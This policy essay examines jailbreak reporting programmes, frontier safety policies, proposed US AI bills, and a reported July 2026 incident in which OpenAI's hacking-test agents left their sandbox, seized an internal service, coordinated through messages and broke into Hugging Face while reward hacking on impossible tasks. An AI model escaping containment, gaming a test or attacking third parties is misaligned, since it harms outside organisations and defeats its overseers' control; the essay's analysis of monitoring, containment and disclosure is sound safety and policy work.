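A researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software can usually report it to the maker, wait a few months for a fix and then publish. Researchers who find jailbreaks often can't do this. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report them. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws.

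OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and similar weapons. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it consents to disclosure, and OpenAI's covers every prompt, output and message. Many attacks work on several companies' models, but the agreements do not make clear whether a researcher may warn the other companies.

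Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, set up after the shutdown, is much more open. Anyone can submit a finding without an NDA, tell other affected companies and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, but the programme pays nothing. Anthropic has also offered a public form for universal jailbreaks on biological threats on its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave go slightly too far when they write that no safe route exists outside the bounties.

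Other companies offer less to people who report jailbreaks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced steps for making a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google tells users to report bad answers through its products, for example with a thumbs-down button, which lets them flag an answer but not explain the method behind it. Google argues that a disclosure programme is unsuitable because jailbreaks take long-term work to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples.

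Researchers also face legal risk, because testing a model for harmful answers usually breaks the developer's terms of use. Security programmes often include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith, but it may not protect testers if it excludes jailbreaks. Developers face legal risk too, because a written record of a reported danger could help someone who later sues them for negligence. A company may therefore find it safer to ignore a report. A law that required companies to log every credible report would remove this incentive.

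### Disputes over severity

The developer usually decides how serious a finding is. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays according to an internal rubric and accepts only jailbreaks that reveal substantial harmful information, as judged by the company's "sole criteria and discretion". Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that companies dispute severity ratings even from FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and set their own timetables for fixes. A company that advertises how well its model withstood outside testing has an incentive to rate a successful attack as minor.

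A public scale such as CJS should help researchers dispute a company's rating, because they could point to the criterion that the company scored too low. But a jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps the technique secret, and full marks if someone posts it online. If companies based bounties or deadlines on the total score, a researcher who kept the technique secret would get less money and a slower fix. Companies could avoid this by calculating the bounty as if the technique were public.

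### Proposals for better reporting

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes now:

- NDAs should let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and let them warn governments and other affected companies at any time.
- Each developer should publish its severity criteria, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert.
- Reporting programmes should run all year and cover both weapons and cyber risks.
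- Companies should routinely share data on jailbreaks and how to stop them. The Frontier Model Forum already has an agreement for this, but the public does not know how much its members use it.

For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse. A researcher would report a jailbreak once. The clearinghouse would rate it, tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the companies a limited period to fix it. It would then help the researcher publish, pay a bounty from a fund supported by the companies, and release statistics on how long each company took to fix jailbreaks.

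The model for this is the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the centre's existing process. FLARE-AI still depends on developers choosing to take part.

Under the government process that CNAS proposes, researchers would have to report straight to officials who can shut a model down. An independent clearinghouse would avoid this, but it would need money from sources besides the companies it rates.

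Models with public weights are harder for either process to handle. The developer cannot fix copies that have already been downloaded, so no waiting period makes publication safe. For those models, the clearinghouse should probably publish a jailbreak's severity but never its method.

### What companies promise in their own policies

Most large developers describe their overall approach to misuse and theft in a frontier safety policy. Like the frameworks under the EU code, these policies usually call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches each dangerous level of ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined a version of Anthropic's policy in December 2025. One such level in that version was the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological, chemical or similar weapon.

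METR compared twelve companies' policies. All twelve included safeguards against misuse, and all but the one from Naver, a South Korean company, included security for model weights. Nine set out conditions for halting a model's release, and eight for halting its development.

These counts measure what companies have promised, not how well their safeguards work. Google and xAI were among the twelve, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were each jailbroken for less than $300. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concludes that the newer policies still have "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

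As with the EU code, the argument for letting companies set their own thresholds is that fixed ones can soon be out of date. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) adds that a hacking ability that seems extreme today may later be part of ordinary defensive work.

That argument applies to thresholds and methods much more than to measurement. Companies can use different safeguards and still have their models take the same test, as all four models on FAR.AI's leaderboard did. A common test with a minimum score would have identified the two weak models and left Google and SpaceXAI to decide how to fix them. Developers with stronger safeguards would lose nothing, and would no longer compete against companies that save money by leaving theirs weak.

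*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would have the government set the whole scale. NIST, the national laboratories and the intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards for each, much as the government already does for nuclear sites and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels, which is very little time to cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They could meet that deadline more easily by starting with jailbreaks, because they could use the CJS criteria and FAR.AI's list of attacks as a first draft.

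## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and the rules proposed after it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Nobody had jailbroken the agents or told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI, campaign groups, the White House and members of Congress have since proposed new safeguards, but Congress has not passed any of the bills.

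### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws by itself. In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that to measure the models' full ability, it had reduced their refusals and switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking in its products. It relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep the agents off the internet. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but a more capable research prototype, which OpenAI never planned to release, caused most of the damage.

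The agents were trying to pass the test, but some of its tasks were impossible, and they kept looking for other ways to succeed. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers and went to get them. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. The agents had also begun leaving messages for one another, so one agent's discovery could help many others.

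The table gives the main dates from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission; an OpenAI team notices such activity around this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about the test; on-call staff advise that it can continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken control of a shared internal service, and switch it off |
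| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8–9 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process its data sets, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into four accounts on other services, using login details already exposed online. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* adds that the agents gained the ability to change Hugging Face's private source code, but the company found no sign of changes to public models or data sets. Many developers build on those files, so a tampered model could have ended up in many products before anyone noticed.

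The agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products.

### How the companies found out

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without knowing where it came from. Techzine's *OpenAI test leads to incident at Hugging Face* reports that the company first blamed an "external AI agent". Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 logged events with help from GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with public weights. It ran the model on its own hardware so that the logs, which contained stolen credentials, stayed inside the company.

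On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer worried about its own data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Responders then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its breach. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it to its own agents.

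OpenAI's first account credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. The August report is more informative because it also describes the warnings in May, June and early July. The decision to resume testing on 7 July is especially hard to defend because OpenAI had just learned that its agents could take over a service meant to contain them. It had fixed the flaw it knew about, but the agents soon found another way out. The company concedes that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

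OpenAI had a good reason to reduce refusals, since a model that refuses to hack reveals little about how well it can hack. But OpenAI could have run an alert-only version of its products' automatic review system throughout the test, because a monitor that only alerts staff does not lower a model's score. OpenAI later ran the review system on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions.

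### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut the research environment's network access. Five days later, it stopped training and using the prototype and all models derived from it. The company's longer-term plan includes stronger isolation, automated attacks on its own defences, monitoring of models' written reasoning, and a central process for responding to incidents.

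Despite these measures, another research model gained limited internet access in September, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training ran without live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A fast stop would have helped on 27 June only if the on-call staff had decided to use it.

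### Why existing rules fit the incident poorly

Most AI security rules are designed for cases where an outsider attacks the system or a user misuses it. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised third parties. In this incident, the system itself attacked a third party. Jailbreak ratings do not help either, because OpenAI itself had turned down the safeguards, and no user had bypassed them.

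Rules that apply only once a model is released also come too late. Executive Order 14409 invites developers to share new models with the government before other partners get them, but OpenAI did not plan to give the prototype to any partner. Criminal hacking laws generally punish people who break in intentionally, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack anyone.

The EU's code of practice comes closer because it covers loss of control and serious cybersecurity breaches, but lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to models still in testing. Even a strict reporting deadline would have done little to help Hugging Face during the attack, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible.

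A more suitable rule would apply to testing. It could require anyone who tests a model for dangerous abilities to contain it, monitor it and stop the test if it escapes, whether or not they plan to release it. That is easier to achieve than preventing every jailbreak. OpenAI's agents escaped through a service that let them install software. A test machine with all the necessary software already installed would not need a connection to that service.

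### What OpenAI and EFF want

On 21 October, OpenAI asked governments to make security duties binding. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that model developers, companies that host or deploy models, and users must all secure the systems they control. It cites the Hugging Face incident as a reason for stronger industry-wide standards. OpenAI also wants governments to give defenders advanced AI before powerful hacking tools become widely available.

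It makes some sense to spread the duties this widely, because the agents exploited credentials that users had left exposed, flaws in Hugging Face's software and a failure in OpenAI's sandbox. But the heaviest duties should fall on the company that runs the test. OpenAI was running this one and had received several warnings, so it had a better chance to prevent the attack than someone who had left a password in a public file and could hardly have foreseen this use of it.

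OpenAI's earlier blueprint, from June, would have made government testing mandatory. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that this requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with new models. It also found that the blueprint treated liability for severe harm as a single principle, without turning it into a workable standard. Liability would give a company a financial reason to prevent accidents that no specific rule anticipates.

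The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, puts more emphasis on established security practice. In *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, McKinney and Python (2026) argue that basic precautions would probably have prevented recent AI breaches, including those at Hugging Face and the Australian health system. They also criticise developers for not detecting most of the incidents until long afterwards. Earlier, in September’s *EFF to Lawmakers*, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) named stronger sandboxing and monitoring as measures that could have prevented or limited the Hugging Face attack. They want new laws to close gaps in existing ones and focus on risks that incidents have already demonstrated.

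Some security specialists similarly argue that testing and familiar security controls can largely manage the danger from AI agents, as Johnson (2026) reports in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*.

EFF's case is strongest on detection. OpenAI needed no new technology to stop the test after the June alert or to keep it stopped in July. The case is somewhat weaker on prevention, because the agents used flaws unknown to the software's maker, which prompt patching could not have fixed. OpenAI concludes in its report that limited access, isolation and strong authentication still matter, but that a company should use several independent controls and assume that any one may fail.

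That advice would be fairly easy to turn into law. An inspector could check whether a hacking test had a route to the internet, whether different tests shared credentials, and who had authority to restart a test after an escape. OpenAI used one shared credential for many of its research jobs until July, then removed it from new jobs. A company could fix a problem like that without better AI models or a new scientific method.

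### The September accord and the auditor deadline

A coalition demanded in a September letter that government, rather than the companies, set AI safety standards. Late that month, President Trump and AI executives agreed to a voluntary accord.

The White House also has a task force, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported its launch in early October. The task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an edition of the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

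No federal statute requires these audits, but developers may hesitate to treat the deadline as optional after seeing the government take two Anthropic models offline in June. A company could sign a contract by the end of the year, but a serious audit would take longer.

The government should also specify what auditors can see, as Illinois does in its state law, and whom they must tell if they find an urgent danger. An auditor who saw only OpenAI's written policies in June might have found nothing wrong, while one who could read monitoring alerts and question the on-call staff might have asked why the test was still running. Auditors need protection from losing their contracts for reporting bad news.

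### The three main bills in Congress

Three bills, the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, would give federal oversight a basis in statute. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER, as revised | SAFE AI | MONITOR |
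|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Safety and security requirements | No binding federal safety standards | Models must meet standards set by the government | Developers must satisfy the regulator to get a licence |
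| Power over release | The government can block a dangerous model | The commerce secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | No release without approval |
| Stage in early December 2026 | Revised version released in November | Discussion draft | New Senate bill |

FRONTIER has changed the most. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan then introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill on 23 July. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that this took only seven weeks, which is fast for Congress.

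That version, H.R. 9925, set heavier duties for larger developers, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It also aimed to replace differing state rules with uniform national ones.

Trahan's November revision instead sets a federal minimum that states can exceed. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision also adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems train more powerful successors by themselves. Obernolte has not joined the revised bill, though Trahan is still talking to him.

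SAFE AI goes further. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office announced the outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and the discussion draft followed within about two weeks. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before it released them. The bill would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities, or the inputs to their development, and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

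A limit on inputs such as computing power would be easier to enforce than a limit on ability, because inspectors can count chips, while experts may disagree about whether a model has become 20% or 50% more capable.

### How the bills would apply to a case like July's

The prototype that attacked Hugging Face was not meant for release, so a licence required only before release might never have applied to it. This is a weakness in MONITOR's approach, at least for accidents during testing. SAFE AI's rule on internal use comes closer to covering such accidents. But the agents escaped during an evaluation, so a law that requires more evaluations could also create more chances to escape unless it sets containment rules.

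SAFE AI's liability rule would apply more directly, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Suppose a company like Hugging Face spends $2 million rebuilding its systems after another developer's agents break in. It might currently have to prove that the developer was careless, which could require a long fight over internal records. Under a rule like this, it could recover the money by showing that the agents caused the damage. Developers would have a reason to pay for better containment before an accident.

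The bills would also have different effects if the regulator were understaffed. If MONITOR's regulator had ten models to review and enough staff for only five, the other five would have to wait. FRONTIER appears to let the government block a release without requiring a licence, so companies could release those five unless the government stepped in. Understaffing would therefore delay developers more under MONITOR and expose the public to more risk under FRONTIER.

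Commenting on OpenAI's June blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology suggested that government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than those by a new private industry, since there were only about five frontier laboratories. That argument supports SAFE AI's approach, provided Congress pays for enough evaluators. Private verifiers might expand more quickly later, but they need strong independence rules if the companies they test also pay them.

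### Arguments against the bills

Opponents of strict regulation worry that it would hold back American companies. Obernolte said when introducing FRONTIER that Congress had to keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation." Another Republican, Nathaniel Moran, wants safeguards that still let the country move fast, according to Hashim and colleagues. A licensing requirement could delay a useful model that turns out to be safe, and a bank might then wait longer for a tool that finds flaws in its systems.

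This is a fair objection to a slow or unpredictable licence, but a weaker defence of the administration's current, unpublished review system. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as formalising that approach, and developers would probably find a statute easier to plan around than private negotiations with officials.

EFF argues for focusing on demonstrated risks. The danger of AI improving too fast is harder to prove than a break-in at Hugging Face, but a rule written only after recursive self-improvement had gone wrong could come too late. Congress could start with rules on containment and incident reporting, for which the evidence is already strong, and require companies to disclose how much of their research AI performs. Those disclosures would help Congress decide whether limits on the pace of development were necessary.

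People who want stronger rules object to SAFE AI's timing. It would allow emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If it became law in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028. Regulators need time to recruit evaluators and write standards, but a requirement to keep dangerous tests off the internet could start much sooner.

### Other bills and what happens next

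Companies are promoting their own ideas in Congress. Anthropic circulated a draft bill to lawmakers, and the draft leaked. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the Obernolte–Trahan bill and could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today.

In July, members of the House proposed a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has since supported the general idea. This power could help against an ongoing attack, but in July nobody knew which models to shut down until a week after the break-in ended. It would work much better alongside a duty to monitor agents and keep records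 that identify them.

Other proposals include the American AI Security Act and a bill to create an AI Safety Board, which opponents blocked.

In September, Schiff (2026) called for a law, arguing in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that voluntary action would not bind every company. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, which Democrats will control, but President Trump could veto them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Of the three current versions, only SAFE AI has a Republican sponsor, and so far it has just one.
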